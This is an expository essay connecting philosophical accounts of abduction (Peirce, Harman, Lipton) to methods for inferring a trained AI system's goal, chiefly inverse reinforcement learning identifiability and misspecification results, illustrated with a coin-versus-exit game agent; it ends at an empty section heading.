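# Inferring a trained AI system's goal: choosing among fixed candidates and generating new ones

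## Two meanings of abduction, and what it means to infer a system's goal

Abduction is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them, as a doctor does when reasoning from symptoms to a disease. Artificial intelligence researchers do the same when they infer a trained system's goal from its behaviour, and they have several methods for doing so. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms compute a goal for which the observed behaviour would be the best choice. Bayesian goal attribution gives each possible goal a probability and revises it as more behaviour is observed. In a behavioural audit, an investigator prompts a system and examines its responses for goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend.

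Methods for inferring a trained AI system's goal usually choose from a set of candidates fixed in advance. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether abduction means choosing an explanation or generating one. The disagreement matters for AI too, because a method that can only choose will never find a goal outside its set of candidates.

### Peirce's schema and three readings of it

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction" for a kind of inference that he wanted to set apart from deduction and induction. A deduction guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true. An induction, in the narrow sense, extends an observed frequency to a new case: most people in a district are rich, so this resident probably is too. An abduction reaches for something that would account for what someone has seen. Peirce revised the idea over several decades and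 used other names for it along the way, among them "hypothesis" and "retroduction". A common complaint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* repeats with some sympathy, is that no coherent picture emerges from his writings. The statement that later authors quote most often comes from the lectures on pragmatism that he gave at Harvard in 1903. It has three steps:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
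2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, takes C to be the fact that a burning object goes out in a vacuum. Antoine Lavoisier held that burning is the combination of a substance with oxygen. If he was right, the flame should go out, so there is reason to suspect that he was right. But the older phlogiston theory, according to which a burning object releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, also implies that the flame should go out, since a vacuum contains no air to receive the phlogiston. The two theories contradict each other, yet the schema gives reason to suspect that each is true. Dellsén concludes that Peirce's abduction is either not a rule of inference or a very weak one.

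On the generative reading of Peirce, abduction produces explanatory hypotheses. His 1903 texts favour this reading. In them, Peirce describes abduction as the forming of an explanatory hypothesis and as "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". The inquirer later uses deduction to derive testable consequences from the hypothesis and induction to check them. Peirce thought hypotheses come from insight, an instinct for guessing that both supplies them and keeps out the wild ones. A physicist who meets a new phenomenon could invent trillions of explanations, such as the conjunctions of the planets or a mystical word that the dowager empress of China spoke a year earlier. Peirce thought that in practice, insight brings the physicist close to the right explanation within a dozen guesses.

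The generative reading has well-known difficulties. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second step, so the reasoner must have thought of it before drawing the conclusion. Another difficulty, which Mohammadian calls fatal in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, concerns instinct. Peirce held that reasoning is deliberate and under the reasoner's control, while instinct is neither. If abduction is instinctive guessing, it therefore cannot be a kind of inference, yet Peirce never gave up the claim that it is.

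In the evaluative sense, which is the usual one today, abduction means judging which available hypothesis best explains the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) states a textbook version of the rule in order to criticise it. Given evidence E and candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ, the reasoner should infer that the candidate that best explains E is true. The rule takes the list of candidates as given, so it is reliable only if the best explanation on the list would usually also be better than those nobody considered. This condition is behind the objection that the reasoner may end up with the best of a bad lot.

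New information can also easily overturn conclusions of this kind, even when every earlier premise still holds. Suppose that two friends have fallen out badly and that someone then sees them jogging together. The best explanation may be that they have made up. But if the observer then learns that they are former business partners with money matters still to settle, that explanation may no longer be the best one. Similarly, when an observer infers a system's goal from its behaviour, a further observation or a further candidate goal can overturn the conclusion.

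On a third reading, abduction ranks hypotheses by whether they are worth pursuing. Mohammadian calls this the "pursuitworthiness" reading, a label from a 2008 paper by Daniel McKaughan. The reasoner again has several hypotheses but asks only which one to test first, and the answer depends largely on how easy each one is to test. In 1964 and 1965 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up a faint noise wherever they pointed their antenna. It might have come from New York City, from pigeons nesting in the antenna, from a recent atomic test, or, as they later learned, from the Big Bang. It made sense to test New York first, because that required only turning the antenna towards the city. Testing it first did not imply that New York was the most likely source, and it turned out not to be the source. Pfister (2022), in *Towards a theory of abduction based on conditionals*,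 quotes Peirce's remark that the best hypothesis is the one that is easiest to refute if it is false, and that this matters far more than how likely it is.

This reading also has trouble as an account of Peirce's schema, because none of the schema's three steps involves cost. For example, the hypothesis that somebody will pay Mohammadian a million dollars for his paper would make his writing it a matter of course, but it isn't worth investigating. Mohammadian proposes combining the generative reading with the third one, so that abduction covers both the instinctive guess and the rule-governed ranking that follows it. He and McKaughan both reject the evaluative reading as an interpretation of Peirce.

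The schema's date matters a little for this dispute. Yu and Zenker (2017), in *Peirce Knew Why Abduction Isn’t IBE*, assign it to the "early Peirce", who treated inference chiefly as a way of deciding for or against a hypothesis. Mohammadian traces it to the Harvard lectures of 1903, and Pfister also counts it among the later works. By then Peirce treated abduction as the first stage of inquiry and stressed its role as a source of ideas. The later date therefore helps Yu and Zenker's main thesis, which is that only generating hypotheses counts as abduction in Peirce's sense.

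### How inference to the best explanation came to share the name

If Peirce did not use "abduction" to mean choosing the best explanation, someone else must have given it that meaning. People usually attribute it to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who published a short paper called "The Inference to the Best Explanation" in 1965. Harman described inferring that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other. He noted that several hypotheses will usually explain the evidence, so the reasoner must be able to reject the rivals before the inference is warranted. He suggested judging explanations by their simplicity, their plausibility, how much they explain and whether they avoid ad hoc assumptions, but he did not elaborate on these criteria.

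Harman's main aim in that paper was to show that ordinary generalisation, from all observed cases to all cases, is warranted only when the general claim is the best explanation of the observations. He remarked in passing that his inference "corresponds approximately" to what others had called abduction, the method of hypothesis and several other names. According to Yu and Zenker, the word "abduction" appears nowhere else in the paper. The Peirce scholar William McAuliffe blamed Harman for the confusion. The chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* defends him, arguing that "approximately" does not mean the two are identical and that an introductory remark is not Peirce scholarship. This defence seems fair, especially since Harman chose a new term, as Dellsén reports, to avoid the misleading suggestions of the old ones.

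Later writers were less careful than he was. In artificial intelligence, John and Susan Josephson's 1994 book defined abduction as inference to the best explanation from the outset. Peter Lipton, who developed the idea most fully, wrote in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) that Peirce had developed one version of the model under the name "abduction". Yu and Zenker find no support for this in Peirce's examples. In one example, Peirce lands in a Turkish province, meets a man on horseback under a canopy held by four horsemen, and infers that the man is the governor. He considers no other candidate. Their point is good, but Peirce adds that the governor was the only person he could think of who would receive such an honour, which comes rather close to choosing from a list with one entry.

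Lipton also changed Harman's idea in ways that matter for inferring goals. In place of the slogan, he proposed that one infers the best of the available competing explanations, and only if it is good enough, so a reasoner may consider every candidate and accept none. He also distinguished two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one the evidence supports most strongly, and the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely right but explains almost nothing. Lipton held that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, because being told to infer the likeliest explanation gives them no method for finding it.

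Campos (2011), in *On the distinction between Peirce’s abduction and Lipton’s Inference to the best explanation*, argues that Peirce described how people generate hypotheses, while Lipton described both how they generate them and how they judge them. Pfister describes the two parts of Lipton's account as filters. The first uses background knowledge and comparison with similar cases that turned out differently to produce a small set of promising hypotheses. The second picks the hypothesis from that set with the greatest explanatory merit. Most discussions of inference to the best explanation focus on the second filter and take the candidates as given, as do most methods for inferring goals.

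### Selective and creative abduction

A second distinction, between selective and creative abduction, does not depend on what Peirce meant by the word. Magnani proposed it in a 2001 book, and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has since built a classification of abductive patterns around it. Selective abduction chooses the best explanation from a given set of candidates, while creative abduction introduces a hypothesis or concept that was not in the set. A chemist who asks whether the oxygen theory or the phlogiston theory better explains how flames behave is using selective abduction. Whoever first thought of explaining combustion by a gas that no existing theory mentioned used creative abduction.

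Pfister divides creative abduction further. He treats every abduction as resting on a conditional, "if this, then that", whose second half is the fact to explain. A reasoner who already knows the conditional only has to select it. Otherwise the reasoner has to create it, either by connecting two familiar facts for the first time or by forming a new concept for the first half. Similarly, an observer inferring a goal may pick it from a list, combine familiar features of the situation into a goal that nobody had written down, or need a feature that the existing description of the situation lacks.

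The given set is clear when a programmer types in a list, but much less clear when a person is reasoning. Schurz suggests that someone who sees footprints on an empty beach scans a huge store of remembered scenarios, mostly without noticing, and that only the minimally plausible ones reach consciousness. On that view, even an instant guess is a selection. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* objects that Schurz offers no evidence for this psychology, and that a beachcomber who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled out, even unconsciously, that it shaped the marks. This last point holds whatever the right psychology is, because a reasoner can reject only hypotheses it can represent. For a computer program, we can in principle inspect which hypotheses those are.

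### Why observers have to infer a system's goal

Even the people who built an AI system, presumably with a purpose in mind, may need to infer its goal because of how developers train such systems. In reinforcement learning, developers write a rule that scores behaviour rather than specifying what the system should do in each situation. They let the system act many times and run an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Because the score depends on what the system did, two systems that behave the same way in training earn the same score, even if they would behave differently in a situation that training never contained.

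The trained system is a large collection of numbers, none of which is labeled "goal". Researchers can examine those numbers directly, but they still need a hypothesis about what the internal activity is for. The developers know which scoring rule they used, but they can't tell from that alone what the system will aim at once circumstances change.

To state this precisely takes a few terms. Write *s* for a situation, or state, and *a* for an action. A policy, π(*a* | *s*), is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses actions in each situation. A reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*), is a rule that assigns a number to states or actions. The value of a policy under a reward function is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect, with later rewards usually counting for less:

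V_R(π) = E[ *R*(s₀, a₀) + γ*R*(s₁, a₁) + γ²*R*(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over all possible random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. A policy is optimal for *R* if no other policy has a higher value under *R*.

Reward functions have two roles that are easy to confuse. Developers use a reward function to score the system during training. After training, observers use one to represent the goal they attribute to the system, and it may differ from the one the developers wrote. From here on, inferring a goal means inferring a reward function in the second role.

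A reward function alone predicts no behaviour. Someone who wants a coin but cannot find the way may end up anywhere. The observer therefore also needs a behavioural model, which is the assumed link from a reward function to behaviour. The simplest model is perfect optimality: the system always takes an action that is best for *R*. A common alternative allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

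P(*a* | *s*, *R*) ∝ exp( β · Q_R(*s*, *a*) )

In this formula, Q_R(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the system can expect if it takes action *a* now and acts well afterwards, and β measures how reliably it chooses the better action. If the expected totals of two actions differ by 1, the system picks at random when β = 0 and picks the better action about 88 per cent of the time when β = 2. As β grows, its choices approach perfect optimality. The second step of Peirce's schema relies on this behavioural model, because "If the system had this goal, this behaviour would be a matter of course" is true or false only relative to some assumption about how the system turns goals into actions.

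The last term is the candidate class, the set of goals or reward functions that a method can return. The class can have as few as two members, or it can be infinite, as when a researcher picks ten measurable features of a situation and lets the method give them any weights. Such an infinite class is still fixed, because no choice of weights produces a goal that depends on an eleventh feature.

### The coin and the exit

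In a simplified example, developers train an agent to run through the corridors of a video game. Every training level has a coin at the exit, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when it gets there. After enough training, the agent reliably reaches that spot in levels it has never seen. An observer wants to infer the agent's goal and considers two candidates, "seeks the coin" and "seeks the exit".

The candidate goals can be written as simple reward functions. R_coin is 1 when the agent reaches the square with the coin and 0 otherwise, and R_exit is 1 when it reaches the square with the exit and 0 otherwise. In the training levels, the coin and the exit are always on the same square, so the two functions return the same number for every step the agent could take. Therefore V_coin(π) = V_exit(π) for every policy π, and any mixture that gives weight *w* to the coin and 1 − *w* to the exit has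 the same value too. This means the training reward cannot favour one of these goals over another, whichever one the developers had in mind when they wrote the scoring rule. Something else may make the agent more likely to learn one of them, for instance if the network can detect a bright coin more easily than a door, but the developers cannot learn that from the score.

The observer is no better off, because the agent would run to the end of the level whether it sought the coin or the exit, just as oxygen and phlogiston both explain why a flame dies in a vacuum. Ten thousand more levels of the same kind would not help decide between the two goals. The observer could always say that the agent tends to go where it goes, which can't be wrong, but like explaining opium's effect by its "dormitive power", this doesn't help predict what the agent will do in a new level.

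Lipton's work on contrastive explanation suggests that the training levels are missing a contrast. Many requests for an explanation have the form "why this rather than that?", and a good answer cites something that made the difference. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. In the training levels, the agent never had to choose between the coin and the exit, so we can't ask why it went to the coin rather than to the exit.

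So the observer builds 50 test levels in which the agent does have to choose. In each level the corridor forks, with the coin on one branch and the exit on the other, and the observer records which branch the agent takes. A perfectly optimal agent takes the coin's branch in all 50 levels if it seeks the coin and in none if it seeks the exit. Under a noisy behavioural model, both candidates allow for some lapses, and the observer has to weigh how many. In the textbook rule, the 50 recorded choices are the evidence E and the two goals are H₁ and H₂. The inference is a selective abduction because the observer wrote down both candidates before the first test level began.

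### Three methods as one form of inference

Inverse reinforcement learning, Bayesian goal attribution and behavioural audits come from different research communities and look quite different in practice, but all three can be seen as forms of abduction. Each involves behaviour to explain, candidate goals, and a way to tell better explanations from worse ones. They differ most in how explicitly the candidates are specified. The two mathematical methods need someone to write down a candidate class before the calculation can start. An auditor may begin with a checklist and then follow up a suspicion that arose only during the search, so audits leave the most room for creative abduction.

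| Method | What serves as evidence | Where the candidates come from | How the candidates are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A policy, or recorded runs of a system or person performing a task | The designer's choice of states and features, which fixes the reward functions that the algorithm can return | By whether the observed behaviour is optimal, or nearly so, under the candidate, with an extra rule to break ties |
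| Bayesian goal attribution | A sequence of observed actions, such as the 50 choices of branch | A list or a parametrised family of goals, each with a probability before the evidence | By that prior probability multiplied by the probability of the actions under the candidate and the behavioural model |
| Behavioural audit | Responses to prompts and staged situations, often with follow-up questions | A checklist of known tendencies, the investigator's experience, or suspicions that arise during the search | By the investigator's judgement of how well the candidate accounts for the responses, and by further tests |

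## The case for fixed candidates: what inverse reinforcement learning guarantees

Fixing the candidates in advance lets researchers prove theorems about goal inference. A typical guarantee in inverse reinforcement learning is that, whichever reward function in a given class is the true one, an algorithm that assumes a given model of behaviour will arrive at one that resembles it. Researchers have to specify the class and the model before they can state such a guarantee, let alone prove it. They can then work out how much behaviour they need to observe to estimate the reward function, and which goals they couldn't tell apart however much they observed.

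### When a reward makes the behaviour optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem formally in 2000, asking which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal, given full knowledge of the policy and of how the environment responds to actions. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the state, so an environment with N states has a list R of N rewards. Let P_a be the table of probabilities with which action *a* leads from each state to each other state, and let P_π be the same table when the observed policy chooses the actions. The list *v* of values, one for each starting state, satisfies *v* = R + γP_π*v*, where γ is the discount factor. Solving for *v* gives *v* = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

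The policy is optimal if the system could never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. The reward for the current state is the same either way, so only the places to which the actions lead matter, and P_π*v* has to be at least as large as P_a*v* in every state. Substituting the formula for *v* gives the condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action *a*

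The observer knows everything to the left of R, so this is a set of linear inequalities in the N unknown rewards. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) describes Ng and Russell's version of the task as a linear feasibility problem, which standard software can solve.

If the agent goes to the coin in one of the forked levels from the coin example, and the level ends at the end of either branch, the inequalities reduce to the single requirement that the reward at the coin be at least as large as the reward at the exit. Coin and exit rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 1 and 0.99, or 0 and −5.

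Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it. All-zero rewards do so for every policy in every environment, because any matrix multiplied by a list of zeros gives zeros. If every reward is zero, no action is worse than another, so all behaviour is optimal. The all-zero reward therefore fits whatever the system does, so it is useless as an explanation. One remedy, which goes back to Ng and Russell, is to require that the observed action beat the alternatives by some margin. Later researchers added other rules for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as preferring the reward whose associated policy is as random as the evidence allows. These rules exclude the all-zero reward or make it unattractive, but the choice among the remaining candidates then depends on the designer's rule, because they all fit the behaviour equally well.

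### Returning every reward that fits

Metelli and colleagues avoid the choice by estimating the whole set of compatible rewards, which they call the feasible reward set. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and rewards *r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) between −1 and 1 that may differ from one step *h* to the next. A reward function belongs to the set if, under it, no action in any state at any step would be better than what the observed policy does. Earlier work had found an explicit formula for all such rewards:

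*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = Vₕ(*s*) − E[Vₕ₊₁(*s*′)] − Aₕ(*s*, *a*) · 1[the policy never takes *a* in *s* at step *h*]

Here *s*′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that action *a* may lead to, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To build a compatible reward, we first choose any number Vₕ(*s*) for each state and step to serve as the total reward still to come, with zero after the last step. The first two terms then make all actions in a state equally good. Next, we choose any penalties Aₕ(*s*, *a*) of zero or more and subtract them from the rewards for actions that the policy never takes. The compatible rewards are exactly those built this way whose values stay between −1 and 1.

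The formula shows that even perfect knowledge of an optimal policy reveals little about the reward. The behaviour determines which actions may carry a penalty, but not how large the penalties are or whether there are any. It also places no constraint on V beyond the limits on the size of rewards. An observer who returns the whole set of rewards at least reports this ignorance accurately, while returning only one conceals it.

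In practice the observer also has to estimate how the environment works. Metelli and colleagues assume a convenient kind of access: the observer can name any state, action and step, and see one randomly drawn outcome. They measure the error of an estimated set by finding, for each reward in either set, the nearest reward in the other, and taking the worst case. Two rewards count as near if they differ little on every state, action and step. Now consider any algorithm that, on every problem, keeps this error to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Metelli and colleagues proved that for some problem the average number of samples it needs, E[τ], satisfies:

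E[τ] ≥ (1/1024) · (H³SA / ε²) · (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of exceeding it. The theorem requires δ to be at most 1/32 and the task to have at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps. This version also assumes the observer already knows the policy. When the environment responds the same way at every step, H² replaces H³ and the constant becomes 1/512.

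For a task with 10 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, an error of 0.1 and a δ of 1/32, the first bound is about 12,600 samples. Halving the permitted error quadruples this number. Doubling the number of states in a large task also roughly quadruples it, because S appears both outside and inside the bracket. Metelli and colleagues then analysed a simple algorithm that samples every combination of state, action and step equally often until its estimates are precise enough. The number of samples it needs matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. So for this class of rewards, we know roughly how much data is necessary and how much is enough, which is rare in the study of goal inference.

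The guarantee depends on the candidate class. A narrower class can narrow down the goal further, but it can also make the result sensitive to small errors in the estimated environment. With the full class of bounded rewards, a small error produces only a small error in the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues show that this fails if the observer allows only rewards that depend only on the state. In their example, the observed action leads to one of two states, and the probability of the first is either slightly above or slightly below one half. An alternative action makes the two states equally likely. If the probability is slightly above one half, choosing the observed action implies that the first state is worth at least as much as the second. If it is slightly below, the choice implies the reverse. A tiny error in the estimated probability thus moves the feasible set by at least 1, on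 a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. The full class avoids this problem because it includes rewards for the action itself, which can offset the difference.

### Grading candidates by how well they fit

The feasible set is also impractical for large environments. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that an algorithm learning the policy from samples may need at least one sample from every state, even when the environment has a simple linear structure. Their proof uses a one-step task with two actions and a class of rewards with a single feature, so that the first action earns the same amount in every state and the second always earns 0. If the policy takes the first action everywhere, the feasible set contains every reward that gives this action between 0 and 1. If the policy takes the second action in just one state and the first everywhere else,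 the first action must earn exactly 0, so only the all-zero reward is left. An algorithm that has skipped one state cannot determine which of these sets is correct. Sampling every state is infeasible for an agent that sees a video game screen.

Lazzati and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no test with a score. For a candidate reward *r* and observed policy π, they define

C(*r*) = (highest value that any policy can reach under *r*) − (value of π under *r*)

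A score of 0 means that the policy is optimal for *r*, so the rewards with score 0 are exactly the feasible set. Suppose someone who can choose a muffin, a cake or soup takes the muffin. Consider two candidate rewards, one that assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup, and another that assigns 0 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Neither is in the feasible set, because both rate the cake above the muffin. But the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1, which matches the intuition that the first is nearly right.

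Their algorithm first explores the environment, then takes a candidate reward as input, estimates its score, and accepts it if the estimate falls below a chosen threshold. With high probability, its estimates are within ε of the true scores for all candidates at once. In an environment that is linear in *d* known features, the exploration it needs grows with H⁵*d*²/ε² for fixed δ, ignoring logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of states. This extends the guarantees to environments far too large for estimating the feasible set.

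One limitation is that the score shrinks along with the reward. Dividing every number in the bad muffin reward by 100 lowers its score to 0.01, the same as the good reward's, and the all-zero reward still scores a perfect 0. A threshold therefore means little unless the candidates are on a common scale. Another limitation is that the algorithm only accepts or rejects rewards it is given. This is purely selective abduction, so the user must propose every candidate.

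### Which rewards a behavioural model can separate

So far we have modelled behaviour as perfectly optimal, except in grading near misses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, vary the behavioural model and examine how much depends on it. They wrote mainly with human preferences in mind, but their theorems are about policies, so they apply equally to a trained system.

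A reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) can depend on the state, the action and the next state. A behavioural model is a function *f* that takes a reward function and returns a policy. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy *f*(R*), and with unlimited data a sound algorithm settles on some reward R′ for which *f*(R′) = *f*(R*). Each behavioural model therefore sorts all reward functions into groups that *f* maps to the same policy. Because every reward in a group predicts exactly the same behaviour, data can identify the group that contains R* but not which reward in that group is R*.

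Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the rewards in a group have in common. The strictest standard that Skalse and Abate use in their main results is that two rewards should rank all policies in the same order, from best to worst. They prove that two rewards do so exactly when one can turn the first into the second by some combination of three changes:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
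- Potential shaping adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step, where Φ assigns any number to each state. Over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can affect.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If a door opens onto either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both rooms becomes 2 in one and 0 in the other.

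To measure partial agreement, they define a family of distances called STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison". The standard version takes all the rewards that differ from a given one only by shaping and redistribution, picks the one that is shortest as a vector, and rescales it to length 1. It does this for both rewards, then takes half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1, the maximum, if they rank them in opposite orders. In between, it reflects how much harm using the wrong reward could do. If the distance is small, a policy that looks better under one reward cannot be much worse under the other. If it is large, some policy that looks better under one is substantially worse under the other.

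By this measure, noisily optimal behaviour leaves no important ambiguity about the reward. Researchers call a system that follows the previous section's noisy model Boltzmann-rational, and Bayesian methods also commonly use this model. All the rewards that fit such a system's policy differ only by shaping and redistribution, so the distance between any two of them is 0. The system's mistakes reveal the relative values of its options, because the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals β times the difference in their expected totals. Suppose a corridor forks three ways, to a coin worth 1, an exit worth 0.5 and an empty room worth 0. With β = 2, the agent takes the three branches about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. An observer who knows β can compute from those frequencies that the exit's reward is halfway between the room's and the coin's.

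An optimal agent would take the coin's branch every time, and the observer would learn only that the coin comes first. The observer couldn't tell whether the exit is nearly as good as the coin or worse than the empty room. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour never guarantees the correct ranking of policies, except in an environment with one state and two actions. They did not calculate how far apart the compatible rewards can be, but expect the distance to be large in typical cases. If the agent instead values the coin and the exit equally but always turns left, the observer may wrongly conclude that whatever lies on the left is better, and so misidentify even which policies are optimal.

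The guarantee for noisy behaviour requires knowing the exact probability of every action, including rare ones. When β is 10, an action whose value is 1 lower than the best action's appears about once in 22,000 choices. A highly competent system with little randomness therefore looks optimal in any data set of realistic size, and the observer faces the same ambiguity as in the optimal case.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over to new environments

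Both results concern rankings in the environment where the observer watched the system. People often infer a goal to predict behaviour somewhere else, and there the guarantee fails completely. Skalse and Abate consider a change in the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. Even if the change affects only a single state, two rewards can fit the observed policy equally well in the old environment and be at the maximum distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to it, in the new one. This holds for every observed policy and all the standard behavioural models.

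Redistribution causes the problem. If a door leads to a red room or a green room with equal probability, a reward of 1,000 for the red room and −1,000 for the green one averages to zero, so it doesn't affect behaviour and the observer cannot detect it. If the probability of the red room rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the average becomes 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20, which would outweigh a coin worth 1. However small the change in the probabilities, a large enough hidden reward would dominate.

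Shaping causes the same problem when the discount factor changes from γ₁ to γ₂. The hidden addition γ₁Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) is harmless under γ₁. Under γ₂ it equals a harmless part, γ₂Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), plus a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(*s*′), which is a real reward for reaching *s*′. If Φ is 1,000 in some state and the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the remainder adds a reward of 10 for every visit to that state. The only exceptions are environments where the system's actions don't affect which states it reaches.

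Defenders of inverse reinforcement learning can fairly reply that these are worst cases. Nobody suspects an agent of valuing a red room at 1,000 and a green room at −1,000, and an algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards will not return that reward. But the behaviour is equally compatible with either reward, so the algorithm's bias determines which one is carried over to the new environment. A better reply is to observe the system in more than one environment. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Cao and others that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity. The 50 forked levels of the coin example do this by separating the coin from the exit.

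### When the behavioural model is wrong

The theorems so far also assume that the system really behaves as the observer's model predicts. Suppose instead that a different function, *g*, produces the behaviour, while the observer goes on assuming *f*. The observer then sees the policy *g*(R*) and looks for a reward R′ such that *f*(R′) = *g*(R*). Skalse and Abate call *f* ε-robust to misspecification with *g* if four conditions hold:

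1. Whenever *f*(R₁) = *g*(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Every policy that *g* can produce is one that *f* can also produce.
3. Whenever *f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
4. *f* and *g* are different functions.

The first condition, which is the important one, requires the inferred reward to be close to the true reward despite the mistake. The second ensures that the observer never meets a policy that the assumed model rules out. The third ensures that the model would work if it were correct, and the fourth only ensures that there is a mistake to tolerate.

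Under this definition, the noisy model tolerates a wrong value of β. If the observer assumes β = 2 and the true value is 4, every inferred reward comes out twice too large, but doubling all rewards leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error the model tolerates if the whole ranking has to be right. The model tolerates much more if only the optimal policies have to be right, which is enough for an observer who wants to know what the system would do at its best in the same environment. The system then only has to take every action with some positive probability and take the best actions most often, whatever the exact frequencies. The model of perfect optimality tolerates no error by either standard.

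None of the standard behavioural models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. A companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), concludes that very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. This matters for trained systems too, because developers know which discount factor they used in training, but the resulting system may weigh the future somewhat differently. An observer also cannot safely infer the behavioural model along with the reward, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to determine both.

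Even a correct model is vulnerable to small errors in the observed policy. A behavioural model is continuous if tiny changes in the reward produce only tiny changes in the policy, which is true of the noisy model. Under the STARC distance, no continuous model is robust to arbitrarily small perturbations of the policy, for any tolerance ε below 1. Suppose a reward R ranks some policies above others, and *c* is a small positive number. The rewards *c*R and −*c*R are both close to the all-zero reward, so a continuous model *f* maps them to nearly the same policy. But the STARC distance ignores scale, and the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. Let *g* be a perturbed version of *f* that differs only in mapping −*c*R to the policy *f*(*c*R). Making *c* small enough makes this change to the policy as small as we like, yet an observer who assumes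 *f* may infer *c*R when the true reward is −*c*R.

At a two-way fork with β = 2, an agent that values the coin at 0.01 and the exit at 0 takes the coin's branch 50.5 per cent of the time, while an agent with the opposite values takes it 49.5 per cent of the time. Over 50 levels, the expected number of trips to the coin differs by only half a trip, so no observer could reliably tell the agents apart, even though their goals are opposed.

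This problem is more serious if such weak goals are plausible. The argument works only because the candidate class includes rewards arbitrarily close to zero, which barely influence the agent's behaviour. If the observer instead assumes that the true reward has length 1 once standardised for shaping and redistribution, the argument fails. For the noisy model, a small enough error in the policy then produces only a small error in the reward. To recover the guarantee, the observer must therefore exclude some goals in advance.

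### What "all reward functions" includes

Researchers routinely make such exclusions. Skalse and Abate discuss restricting the space of reward functions in an appendix to their longer paper (A.5), and they build the restriction into the definition of robustness in their shorter one. The conditions in that definition apply only to rewards in a chosen subset of all reward functions. For example, the observer might know that the reward depends only on the state, or on a few of its features. Skalse and Abate assume that the true reward is in the subset and that the algorithm will also return a reward from it.

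The first of these assumptions is realizability, which means that the candidate class contains the true goal or one equivalent to it. If this assumption is false, the conditions may all hold yet imply nothing about the case at hand. The algorithm can still return a reward from the subset, but the definition does not limit how far that reward may be from the true one.

An observer can't avoid the assumption by considering all reward functions, as most of the theorems in Skalse and Abate's longer paper do. A reward function in their sense assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, so someone must have listed the states and actions first. They note that an observer generally has to know both lists, since a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on states. With three states and two actions there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, and "all reward functions" means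 all lists of 18 numbers. There are infinitely many such lists, but each gives the same reward to any two situations that the description treats as the same state.

A goal that depends on history, such as never taking the same route twice, fits this format only if the states record which routes the system has already taken. Making the description finer requires someone to decide which details to add, and it raises the sample bounds steeply. Adding ten yes-or-no features multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and the part of Metelli and colleagues' lower bound that grows with S² by about a million. Some goals don't fit even with a rich description. Skalse and Abate refer to their earlier work, which contains natural preferences that no reward function can express.

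Suppose that the agent at the fork goes wherever a blue lamp is shining, and that the lamp is on the coin's branch as often as on the exit's. The observer's description records the positions of the agent, the coin and the exit, but no lamps. With unlimited data, the observer finds that the agent takes the coin's branch half the time. In the noisy model, an even split means that the two branches are worth the same. Even though the observer considers all reward functions and calculates correctly, it concludes that the agent is indifferent between the coin and the exit and has no other goal at the fork.

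## The case for fixed candidates: Bayesian ranking of goals

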